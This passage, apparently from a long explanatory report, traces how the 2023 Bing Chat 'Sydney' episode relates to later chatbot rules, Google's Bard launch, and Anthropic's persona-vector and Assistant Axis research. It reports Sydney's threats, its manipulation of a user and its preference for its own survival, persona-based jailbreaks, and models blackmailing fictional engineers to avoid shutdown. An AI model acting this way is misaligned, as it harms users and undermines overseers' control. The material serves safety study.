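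- **Manipulation.** The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and psychological manipulation is one of the methods the rule mentions. Bing Chat's attempts to persuade Roose that he did not love his wife would be a clear violation.
- **Feelings.** The model should not confidently claim to be conscious, or confidently deny it. If a user presses the question, it should acknowledge that the matter is unsettled. Bing Chat's declarations of love would fall foul of this, but the line "I want to be alive" is a harder case, because Roose had asked the chatbot to imagine a hidden self and users may ask for fiction.
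- **Self-preservation.** The model must not pursue its own survival as a goal. Bing Chat told von Hagen that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

The match is close, but OpenAI does not appear to have linked any of these rules to Bing Chat, so we can only infer that they were a response to it. That inference is fairly weak, because any company writing rules for a chatbot would forbid abuse and manipulation, and by 2025 OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to learn from.

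The rule about feelings is the most distinctive of the four because it lets the model discuss whether it has any. The simplest lesson from Sydney would have been to make the chatbot deny having feelings. Microsoft came close to that in February 2023, when Bing Chat began ending conversations in which users asked how it felt. OpenAI's rule suggests that the company was thinking about a wider debate over machine consciousness, not about preventing another Sydney.

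## Did the episode make Google and others launch more cautiously?

Bing Chat probably influenced one feature of Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public on 21 March 2023, which was its limit on conversation length. There is little sign that it slowed the launch. Google announced Bard the day before Bing Chat appeared and released it roughly when it had said it would, despite objections from some of its own reviewers. Google does not appear to have cited Bing Chat as a reason for any of Bard's safeguards, so its influence on the limit is an inference. A year later, Kevin Roose claimed that the whole industry had made its chatbots dull after Sydney, but the evidence for that is even weaker than the evidence that Bing Chat influenced Bard's limit.

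### How Google opened Bard

In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) invited people in the United States and the United Kingdom to sign up for what they called an early experiment. Bard ran on a "lightweight and optimized version" of Google's LaMDA model and often gave several drafts of an answer for users to choose from. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation "to try to keep interactions helpful and on topic".

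Google would not confirm the exact cap but would start quite low and adjust it in response to feedback, MIT Technology Review reported (reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch as *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*, 2023). Eli Collins, one of the two vice presidents, would tell The Verge only that it was a single digit (Pierce, *Google says its Bard chatbot isn’t a search engine*). Bing Chat allowed 15 turns per session by then, so Google began with a stricter limit than Microsoft had at the time.

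Google also restricted Bard's memory of a conversation. Search Engine Land's *Google Bard is here and disappointing vs. Bing Chat and ChatGPT* quotes the FAQ, which described Bard's ability to hold context as "purposefully limited for now". A short memory drops the oldest turns as the conversation continues, instead of clearing everything at once as a cap does.

A short memory alone may not end a quarrel. The invented chatbot from the earlier sections is hostile half the time while it can still read a hostile reply. If it can read only the last w turns, it needs w calm replies in a row before its last outburst drops out of view, which takes on average

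2ʷ⁺¹ − 2

replies. With a memory of two turns, that is 6 replies. With a memory of five turns, it is 62, and a single-digit cap would have ended the session long before then.

The table lists these two limits alongside Bard's other safeguards. The reasons come from the launch post, the FAQ, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the Google staff who spoke to MIT Technology Review.

| Safeguard | Reason Google gave | Main fault it guards against |
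|---|---|---|
| Waitlist in two countries | Early users would help to test and improve Bard | Any fault, because fewer people meet it |
| Small version of LaMDA | Google wanted to be sure it could handle a stronger model | Hard to say, since a smaller model is not always a calmer one |
| Several drafts of an answer | A single answer looks too authoritative | Factual errors |
| "Google It" button | Users can check the answer in Google Search | Factual errors |
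| No medical advice | "Bard is not a doctor" | Dangerous advice |
| Cap on exchanges | Keeps interactions "helpful and on topic" | Drift in long conversations |
| Limited memory | None in the quoted answer, beyond "for now" | Drift in long conversations |

Only the last two target the kind of failure that made Sydney famous. Google was at least as worried about Bard giving wrong answers as about it giving hostile ones.

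### The case that Bing Chat was the cause

Bard opened 32 days after Microsoft introduced its first conversation cap, and Google capped conversations too. Google said it wanted to keep them on topic, which is close to Microsoft's stated aim of preventing drift. Google's product team almost certainly knew about the Sydney episode, since it was the most widely reported chatbot failure of the year and had happened at Google's main rival in search.

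On launch day, the Press Herald reported that the cap was there to stop users from prodding Bard into a combative personality, as had happened with Bing. The article does not attribute this explanation to Google. Its reporters had interviewed Collins and his colleague Sissie Hsiao, and may have heard it from them or supplied the obvious explanation themselves. MIT Technology Review also explained the cap by the tendency of long conversations to go wrong, with Bing Chat as its example, but did not quote anyone at Google saying so.

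Reviewers found that Bard did not start arguments. Liedtke (2023), in *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, spent several hours with it for the Associated Press and saw none of the disturbing behaviour that his colleague Matt O'Brien had seen in Bing Chat. Bard wrote "I love you more than words can ever say" when he asked for a Shakespearean sonnet. He judged it "deliberately tame" most of the time and thought Google was protecting its reputation and its search business. Digital Trends' *Google Bard avoids the critical flaws of Bing Chat* reported surprise at how much better Bard was than Bing Chat, which had argued relentlessly with the reviewer.

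Smithsonian magazine's *Google Launches A.I. Chatbot* collected similar verdicts, including one from an anonymous Google employee who called Bard "more dull" and knew nobody who had got it to say unhinged things. It also described a Bloomberg reporter asking Bard about its dark side, much as Roose had asked Bing Chat about its shadow self. Bard answered that this side would want to make people suffer, then added that it did not really want such things. Bing Chat had similarly hedged its first answer to Roose, but he could go on for another 45 messages, which Bard's cap would have prevented.

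These reviews show that Bard was calmer, but they are weak evidence about why. Bard might have been almost as polite even if its developers had never heard of Sydney. It used a different model, and MIT Technology Review reported that Google had fine-tuned it with RLHF, which Bing Chat may have had little of. Bard may also have lacked live search results. MIT Technology Review wrote that it did not look any up, though Smithsonian magazine, citing The New York Times, said it drew on more recent information from the web than ChatGPT did.

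### What Google had planned before Sydney

When Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, Pichai said that "trusted testers" would use it first and that the public would get access within weeks, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). The public launch came 43 days later. Google had therefore chosen a staged release before Bing Chat misbehaved, and it then kept roughly to its schedule.

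Google was cautious with LaMDA before the Sydney episode. It first showed the model in May 2021 and kept it from the public while employees tested it, and Collins said he had used prototypes of Bard since 2019. On 1 February, before either company had announced its chatbot, MarketBeat (2023) already described Google as more cautious than its rivals about who could use its AI. According to a story in the Press Herald, people familiar with internal discussions said Google feared that releasing the technology too early could damage its reputation.

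Before Bing Chat, Google had already seen that a chatbot that seems to have feelings can unsettle people and attract headlines. Blake Lemoine, one of its engineers, had told The Washington Post that he believed LaMDA was sentient, and Google later fired him.

Google had its own embarrassment in February, when Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional clip and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. That error explains several of Bard's safeguards better than Sydney does. The drafts and the "Google It" button both encourage users to doubt an answer, and Google's demonstration for reporters deliberately included a mistake, an invented scientific name for a house plant.

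The error may also explain why Google changed its description of the product. At its event on 8 February, a senior executive had used Bard to answer the kind of question people type into a search engine. By 3 March the head of Bard was telling employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees it’s ‘a collaborative A.I.’*). The change came after the Sydney episode, but Google had just lost $100 billion over a wrong answer, which gave it an obvious reason to stop presenting its chatbot as a source of answers.

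Collins said at the launch that Google was "pretty much marching down that path that we were on", which is consistent with the dates. However, he was responding to the recent excitement about generative AI, not Bing Chat's conduct, and an executive would be unlikely to say that a competitor had changed his plans.

### What Pichai said, and what he left out

Pichai gave his fullest account ten days after the launch, in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). Roose co-hosted the podcast, so Pichai could easily have mentioned Sydney as a warning.

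Pichai gave other reasons for caution. Bard was Google's first release of its kind, and the company wanted to see what people would ask. It needed their feedback to improve the model and time to build what he called a trust and safety layer. He later added that Google wanted to consult publishers, who depend on visitors from its search engine. He compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, and said it had been important to him not to use a more capable model until Google could handle it well.

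Pichai never gave Bing Chat's behaviour as a reason. The closest he came was a story about talking to LaMDA with his son about two years earlier, while it played the planet Pluto. In his account, it became lonely because it was so far out in space. He found this "kind of unsettling" and compared it to "probably what you went through", evidently meaning Roose's evening with Sydney.

The Pluto story is better evidence for the influence of Google's own experience than for that of Bing Chat. If Pichai remembered it correctly, he had seen a model take on an emotional role well before Microsoft released one that did the same.

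Pichai's silence about Bing Chat is weaker evidence. Neither host asked him directly whether it had changed Google's plans. When Roose brought up Microsoft's launch, he asked about competition, and Pichai praised Microsoft's team and described Google's long use of AI in search. Pichai also declined to call OpenAI reckless for releasing ChatGPT when it did. He was so careful not to criticise competitors that he would probably have avoided the subject of Sydney even if it had been on his mind.

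### Signs that Google was hurrying

Google was moving much faster than it had before ChatGPT. In December 2022 its management declared a "code red", although its CEO, Sundar Pichai, said he had not issued it himself. Google then set up a fast-track review for AI projects, according to the New York Times podcast episode *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023). In the episode, Pichai described this as removing bottlenecks and said the company's commitment to safety was unwavering.

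A Bloomberg investigation, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), was less reassuring. It drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google employees. It reported that one employee who tried Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February, a message asking Google not to launch Bard reached nearly 7,000 people at the company.

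In March, members of the responsible innovation group warned in a risk evaluation that Bard might harm people and should not launch yet. Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled the evaluation, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

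The New York Times had reported much the same dispute earlier in April. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, a long extract by apicciano, says that two reviewers tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Business Insider (2023) noted that both worked under Gennai, so the two investigations very probably describe the same evaluation. Her statement confirms that Google's leaders saw the reviewers' concerns and launched anyway. At Microsoft, by contrast, the Bing team seems to have missed the complaints from India.

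The reviewers reportedly worried about bad information, which a cap on conversation length does little to prevent. Google could therefore have learned from Sydney to keep conversations short and still have accepted a fault that its own staff considered dangerous.

Google did test Bard widely, though. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Pichai told employees that 10,000 trusted testers and about 80,000 Google staff had tried it. At the earlier example's rate of one failure per thousand ordinary conversations, 10,000 testers holding one conversation each would have seen about ten failures. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its rivals.

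Google's use of a small model as a precaution was very brief. On the podcast, Pichai promised to move Bard to the more capable PaLM models within about a week, which would be less than three weeks after the launch. The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models* reported that the first update improved Bard's logic and maths. Google may have prepared the upgrade well in advance, and better arithmetic need not make a chatbot more hostile. But a company waiting to learn from its users would normally take longer, and the poor reviews gave Google a commercial reason to hurry.

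Google also repeatedly called Bard an experiment. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, told MIT Technology Review that this was "a PR trick" that lets large companies reach millions of people while avoiding responsibility for what goes wrong. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of a product with that label. Both explanations are plausible, and either could be true without the Bing Chat episode.

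On balance, ChatGPT seems to have determined when Google launched, and Google's own habits and the telescope error explain most of how it launched. Bing Chat probably led Google to set a stricter cap than it otherwise would have. Google's developers may already have planned some limit, and only an internal document or a participant's account could show what they changed after 14 February.

### Did the industry make its chatbots bland?

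Roose made a much broader claim on the first anniversary of his conversation, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. He wrote that after his column ran, Microsoft gave Bing "a lobotomy" and other companies "locked down their chatbots and stripped out anything resembling a strong personality". He regretted that the backlash had convinced companies this was their only way to avoid ruining their reputations.

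Kevin Roose had tested dozens of chatbots that year and found none with anything close to Sydney's spark. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini struck him as "obsequious dorks", and he thought Copilot should have been called Larry From Accounting. He had also heard that engineers at one technology company had made "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" their top priority for a coming release.

That anecdote is the only direct evidence in the column that Sydney changed another company's product, and it is unconfirmed hearsay about an unnamed company. It also sounds like a joke, though engineers do joke about things that worry them. Even if it is true, the aim it describes is much narrower than making a chatbot bland, since a team could stop its chatbot from pursuing married users and still give it a sense of humour.

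The timing is a bigger problem for Roose's claim. He says companies toned down their chatbots with RLHF and constitutional AI, Anthropic's method based on written principles. But before Bing Chat launched, OpenAI was already using RLHF and Anthropic was using both methods. ChatGPT was already even-tempered enough in February 2023 for people to wonder why Bing Chat was so different. By the time Bard launched, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was saying that the large companies' tools seemed less interesting than those from small start-ups because they had more guardrails.

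Roose himself also offers good alternative explanations. The large developers sell to corporate customers, who will not tolerate outbursts, and they fear regulators, lawsuits and bad press. These pressures would have pushed them towards dull chatbots even if Sydney had never existed. The episode may have given cautious people inside these companies a vivid example to cite. That would be a real effect, but a smaller one than Roose describes.

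His exceptions weaken the claim further. He acknowledges that Replika and Character.AI had built successful businesses on chatbots with strong personalities, and that open-source developers offered less restricted ones. He mentions Meta's celebrity characters and Elon Musk's Grok only to say how bad they were. But even if they failed, both were attempts by well-funded companies to give a chatbot more personality, not decisions to remove it.

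Roose did not want Sydney back. He thought Microsoft was right to rein it in, and he called the choice between "lawless AI homewreckers and censorious AI drones" a false one.

Roose later reported that chatbots had not become uniformly bland. In a column excerpted by Longreads, he wrote that for months after the Sydney story, readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. More than a year after the episode, a version of Meta's Llama 3 answered a question about him with several bitter paragraphs that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." Llama 3 had no connection to Bing, so it may have learned this hostility from published accounts of Sydney in its training text. One reply to one user does not show how often this happened, and the version matters because a model with little chatbot training is much easier to steer into such a role.

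The mainstream chatbots' dullness did not make them safe either. Roose had counted ChatGPT among the dorks, but The Yale Review's *What Was AI?* notes that OpenAI, like Character.AI, faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbot contributed to users' suicides or self-harm.

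## What did Anthropic take from it about keeping a persona stable?

Anthropic does not appear to have connected any change to its chatbot, Claude, with Bing Chat in 2023, although its chief executive called Sydney the best example of how poorly developers control their models. The clearest link came two and a half years after the episode, when Anthropic published a way to measure a model's character traits from its internal activity and cited Sydney as an example of an unstable persona. Later research extended this work to persona drift, which it found in circumstances much like Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing Chat, but it does little to explain the quarrel about *Avatar*.

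### The release of Claude

*Core views on AI safety*, an essay Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, says that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It says Anthropic had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Both decisions can be explained without Bing Chat, and the first came almost a year before the episode.

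The essay appeared 19 days after Microsoft introduced its conversation cap, but it names neither Bing nor Microsoft. It comes closest to mentioning them in a list of ways AI systems had already departed from their makers' intentions, which ends with "sycophancy and a stated desire for power". Readers that month might have thought of the dark wishes Bing Chat had expressed to Roose, but sycophancy, or insincere flattery, was not much of a problem with Sydney, and experiments by Perez and others had already found models expressing a wish to preserve themselves.

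In the essay, Anthropic also asked whether a model playing a deceptive AI is only repeating something close to its training text, or whether the behaviour has become part of how it represents AI assistants in general. People were asking much the same about Sydney at the time, but Anthropic was asking about language models as a whole.

Anthropic made Claude more widely available on 14 March. By then it had spent "the past few months" testing Claude with companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, according to *Introducing Claude* (2023), so the trial probably began before Bing Chat's launch. In the announcement, Anthropic promised "a high degree of reliability and predictability". Any company selling software to businesses would promise the same, though it would have appealed to customers who had read about Sydney.

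Anthropic also advertised that Claude could "take direction on personality, tone, and behavior", as Voicebot reported in *Anthropic Unveils Generative AI Chatbot Claude* (2023). This complicates the idea of a stable persona, because a business may want its chatbot to be brisk or playful. The model has to change its manner when someone with the authority to request it asks, but not because a user has argued with it for an hour. A developer that prevents every change gets something like the Bing Chat of late February 2023, which ended conversations when users asked how it was.

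### What Amodei said about Sydney

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed Bing Chat on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. He said that developers seemed to be bad at controlling their models, because people can ask a model a million things and developers may not have thought of the one that makes it do something crazy. "The best example we've seen of that is Bing and Sydney," he said, though he did not know how Microsoft had trained the model.

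With current models, he also said, "you might get Bing or Sydney or you might get Claude". He meant that the result depends on many details of training, and that a developer can get one of them wrong without understanding what else it affects. If he was right, Claude's better behaviour in 2023 was only weak evidence that Anthropic knew how to produce it reliably.

Amodei said he thought developers needed a way to look inside a model, like an X-ray, so that they would not have to judge it by its replies alone. He hoped they would be better at telling good models from bad ones within two to three years. He did not say that Anthropic had changed anything because of Sydney. Anthropic published its research on character traits two years later, but it is only an inference that Sydney influenced the decision to do it. The March essay, which did not mention Bing Chat, had already described research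 into the inner workings of models as a big bet for the company.

### Written principles and character training

Anthropic first shaped Claude's persona partly through constitutional AI, a method it had published in December 2022 that uses written principles. A second model corrects the first when it departs from the principles, according to a feature by Roose that the forum post *NY Times feature on Anthropic* summarises. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that for its first constitution, or list of principles, Anthropic took widely accepted material from sources such as the UN's declaration on human rights and Apple's terms of service. He thought a constitution should contain only very basic principles that everyone could agree on.

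Basic principles can rule out threats, but they leave much of a model's character undefined. Anthropic addressed this with what it calls character training, which it first used for the Claude 3 models of 2024. According to the company's June 2024 account, the model writes user messages relevant to a chosen trait, such as curiosity, and then several replies that fit the trait. It ranks the replies by how well they fit, and further training teaches it to prefer the ones it ranked highest. Anthropic's staff choose the traits and check how each one changes the model's behaviour.

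Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is far longer than its first and addresses stability directly. It compares Claude to an actor, who can change voice and style for a part while keeping the same values. It also says Claude should resist attempts to unsettle those values through role-play, persistent pressure or appeals to a different "true self". Roose made roughly that kind of appeal when he asked Bing Chat about its shadow self. But by 2026 users had tried similar approaches on many chatbots, and Anthropic does not appear to have linked this passage to his conversation, so any connection is only an inference.

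A constitution describes the persona a developer wants, but training may not produce it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) acknowledged that shaping a model's character was still "more of an art than a science" and proposed a way to measure the result.

### How to find a character trait inside a model

The post, dated 1 August 2025, gives Sydney as its first example of a chatbot whose personality changed dramatically, and mentions its declarations of love and threats of blackmail. Its second example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a brief period sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". The post documents a link between Bing Chat and a research project, but not a change to Claude. Sydney was probably more an illustration than a cause of the research, because the post says that part of the work was inspired by a different discovery, that training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing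 insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other situations.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record these numbers while it writes. The method uses them to find a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait:

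1. A researcher names a trait, such as evil, and describes it in ordinary language.
2. An automated system writes some prompts that should bring the trait out and others that should suppress it.
3. The model answers the prompts while the system records its activations.
4. The system averages the activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that do not, then subtracts the second average from the first.

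If h₊ stands for the activations in replies that show the trait and h₋ for those in replies that do not, the persona vector is

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands. They average (5, 6) in hostile replies and (2, 2) in calm ones, so the vector for hostility is the difference, (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing the vector by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one in the same direction.

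A new reply's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in that direction. A reply with activations (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The calm average scores 2.8 and the hostile average 7.8, so the new reply lies 40 percent of the way from calm to hostile.

A score like this could track something that merely accompanies hostility, such as exclamation marks. To test for this, Anthropic added each vector to the model's activations while it was writing, a technique called steering. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the traits.

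The experiments used two small, openly available models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with some tests of politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. None of these traits exactly matches Sydney's behaviour, but the threat to Marvin von Hagen might have registered as evil, the false claims about the year as hallucination, and the insults as a lack of politeness.

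Sydney's declarations of love are harder to match to a vector, although Anthropic noticed that training samples with requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector.

### Predicting a change of character

Anthropic tested the vectors as a warning system by combining various questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The relevant vector became active before the model began writing a reply that showed the trait, so a developer could step in before the user saw anything. Bing Chat's filter acted later, and users such as Seth Lazar saw threats on the screen before they disappeared.

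This experiment varied the system prompt and did not test a model over a long argument. Anthropic suggested that the vectors could also detect gradual drift during a conversation, which is plausible but needs to be tested separately.

The value of a warning also depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose that one reply in a thousand is hostile, and that a monitor flags 95 percent of hostile replies and 1 percent of calm ones. The share of flagged replies that are really hostile is then

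(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

or about one in eleven. That would be acceptable if the chatbot quietly wrote a new reply each time. If it ended the conversation, most of the people it cut off would have done nothing to cause trouble, much like the users who complained about Bing Chat's disengagements.

Developers can also use the vectors to spot problematic data before training begins. Anthropic used them to estimate how much each sample in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, would strengthen a trait. It then trained separate models on the samples with the highest estimates, the samples with the lowest, and a random selection. The high samples produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the low samples usually produced less. This held even after another model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the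 remaining samples looked harmless to people. For example, answers to vague questions made the model more likely to invent facts.

If Gwern Branwen was right that Microsoft fine-tuned Bing Chat on sample dialogues, a check of this kind might have helped the company test whether dialogues chosen to be entertaining would also make the model more hostile. The check would have been less useful if the trouble came from what the dialogues left out, such as examples of how to recover from an argument.

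### What steering costs

Steering can also suppress a trait, but Anthropic found that doing this after training lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. The two-number example shows why that might happen. Subtracting two units of the hostility direction from the reply with activations (4, 3) lowers its score from 4.8 to the calm average of 2.8. It also changes the activations to (2.8, 1.4), and in a real model the activations also contain information about the subject of the conversation.

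Steering during training worked better. Anthropic added the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trained on harmful data, then removed it. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fitting the data required less change to the model's own character. The company compared this to a vaccine. In its experiments, the models kept most of their good behaviour and lost little or no ability.

Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers should never train a model to look good under inspection, because the inspection then stops being an independent test. Steering a model with a vector during training is milder, since it does not reward the model for a good score, but a developer that does this would still be wise to check the result by some other means.

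### Measuring distance from the usual persona

A persona vector detects only a trait that someone has already named. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general measure of how far a model has moved from its usual persona, whatever it has become instead. Three of the five authors worked at Anthropic, and the method builds on the persona vectors research. The paper's main text does not mention Bing Chat, so its relevance to Sydney is an inference.

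The researchers used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. With five system prompts per role and 240 questions, this produced 1,200 replies for each role. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. Subtracting the average for the roles that a model had fully adopted from the average for its ordinary replies gave what the authors call the Assistant Axis:

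a = mean(ordinary replies) − mean(role-played replies)

A high score on this axis means the model is close to its usual persona. In all three models, the axis closely matched the largest single difference among the roles. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, while ghosts and bards were near the other.

The researchers also compared the usual assistant persona with 240 character traits. The traits least like the assistant included edgy and petty for Llama, and petty and romantic for Gemma. All three words fit Sydney fairly well. Mikhail Parakhin said his team had deliberately made Sydney slightly on edge, but a team that asks for an edgy assistant may be asking for something that a model represents as very unlike an assistant. This is only suggestive, because none of the three models studied was the one in Bing Chat.

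The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as a chatbot. When Lu and colleagues steered two models without chatbot training towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants or other helpful people. This fits the view of Shanahan and colleagues that a chatbot plays a part drawn from its training text. Lu and colleagues concluded that later training moves a model towards the assistant persona but "only loosely tethers" it there.

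### Which conversations cause drift?

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured persona drift in models given personas by a system prompt. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, the models kept to their personas significantly less well after a few turns. Li and colleagues attributed this to "attention decay", in which the model gives less weight to the system prompt as the conversation grows.

Suppose a system prompt has 600 tokens, each turn adds 300, and the model gives every token equal weight. The prompt then receives 67 percent of the weight after one turn, 17 percent after ten, and 3 percent after sixty, about the length of Roose's conversation. Real models do not weigh tokens equally, so these figures are only an illustration.

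Attention decay cannot explain what Lu and colleagues found, because they gave their models no system prompt in their drift tests. Three models more advanced than the ones being tested took turns playing the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four kinds of subject. The tested models stayed near their usual persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

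The messages that caused drift included demands that the model reflect on itself, requests for a particular voice in creative writing, and disclosures of emotional distress. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the model in place. The best-known Bing Chat conversations match this pattern unevenly:

| Conversation | What the user had asked for | Does it match the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
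| Roose's shadow self | Reflection on the chatbot's hidden wishes | Yes |
| Roose's rake | Help with a purchase | Yes, because the chatbot gave an ordinary answer |
| Roose's films and programming languages | A change to ordinary subjects | No, because the chatbot returned to love |
| Von Hagen's threat | The chatbot's opinion of him and of its own rules | Partly |
| The *Avatar* quarrel | Cinema times, then a correction | No |

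The mismatches matter because they include the behaviour users had done least to invite. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. If each message had pushed the model a little further from where it already was, the message should have predicted the movement better.

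This finding is some evidence against the idea that Bing Chat stayed hostile or lovesick because its own earlier replies were still in the context window. Roose's request for help buying a rake fits the finding, but his other attempts to change the subject do not. Bing Chat may have been more influenced by its earlier replies than these models were, perhaps because of its faulty speaker labels or a lack of RLHF. The paper also acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the two influences, because what a user writes depends on the conversation so far.

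Drift does not always lead to harm. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the usual persona, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across models. Distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in compliance. The demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the usual persona.

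### Keeping the model within its usual range

Lu and colleagues then tried to stop the drift with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum score on the Assistant Axis and corrects the model only when it falls below that minimum. If h is the model's activations at one layer, v the axis scaled to length one, and τ the minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v is the score from the earlier example. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the minimum is 5. Activations of (2, 1) score only 2, so the rule adds three units of v, which changes them to (3.8, 3.4) and raises their score to 5. Activations of (6, 4) already score 6.8, so the rule leaves them alone, whereas ordinary steering would change them too.

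The researchers applied the rule to several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that tried to get a harmful answer by giving the model a new persona. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

That is a large improvement but far from complete protection. If 80 percent of such prompts had worked before, about 32 percent would still work. The researchers also chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones.

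The researchers replayed several longer conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. Without the cap, Llama replied, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and later encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. With the cap, it recognised the distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people. In another conversation, Qwen promised an isolated user "I will be with you forever", but with the cap it encouraged other relationships.

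These replies sound a little like Sydney's declarations to Roose, but the simulated users, unlike Roose, had welcomed the intimacy. The models failed by agreeing too readily, which is the danger OpenAI described in 2025. No model turned on its user in the replayed conversations, so there is less evidence that capping would prevent Sydney's hostility. The replays also reused the original user messages, though a real user might have responded differently to the calmer replies.

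### Could these methods have worked on Bing Chat?

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could run these tests on the Bing Chat of February 2023, because they require access to the model's internal activity. The published experiments used much smaller models than those in leading chatbots. Lu and colleagues note that none of the models they tested was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning, and that simulated users may not behave like real people. They also describe using capping in a finished product as an open problem. The persona vectors post demonstrated its method on open models, not on Claude.

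Even with better access, the Assistant Axis would still measure distance from a model's usual persona, which may itself be bad. Researchers would have had to calculate Bing Chat's axis from its ordinary replies. If Parakhin's account is right, those replies already had some of the edge his team had deliberately given them, and a cap would have helped to preserve it.

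## What has the episode been used to argue about alignment?

Commentators have used Bing Chat as evidence that larger models are harder to control, that companies do not understand what they build, that competition leads to careless releases, and that the world had received a warning. Sceptics have used the same conversations to argue that nothing much happened. The episode is good evidence of haste and poor understanding, but it provides little evidence about whether larger models are harder to control. The claim that Sydney's words went on to shape other chatbots is mostly unproven.

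### Hubinger's conjecture about larger models

In February 2023 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger collected screenshots of the hostile conversations in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. By "misaligned" he meant that the chatbot did things Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want, not that it had plans of its own. His main conclusion was that the fine-tuning seemed surprisingly bad, because many of the chatbot's faults were absent or milder in ChatGPT.

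Hubinger then offered what he called "the scary hypothesis", that faults like Bing Chat's might be harder to remove from larger models. Microsoft had said that Bing Chat's model was more powerful than ChatGPT, and experiments by Perez and others, in a paper Hubinger co-wrote, had found that larger models were more likely to express a wish for self-preservation. If so, each new generation would need more correction than the last, and a developer might not know how much.

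Bing Chat and ChatGPT differed in too many ways to test this, including their system prompts, their access to search and probably their amount of RLHF. A better comparison came a month later, when OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT after months of fine-tuning. That chatbot had the same base model as Bing Chat but does not seem to have produced a comparable series of threats. So GPT-4's size did not make the fault impossible to remove, though a larger model might have been different.

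Two chatbots are also too few to establish a trend with model size, and even an established trend is a poor guide to how larger models will behave. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) collected tasks on which larger language models did worse, and helped show that some of these trends reverse as models grow further.

The evidence from later models is mixed. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, models carrying out tasks with software tools sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. These newer, more capable models did better, but Anthropic had also changed their training. A perfect score does not rule out rare failures, since even 1,000 runs without one would be compatible with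 a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

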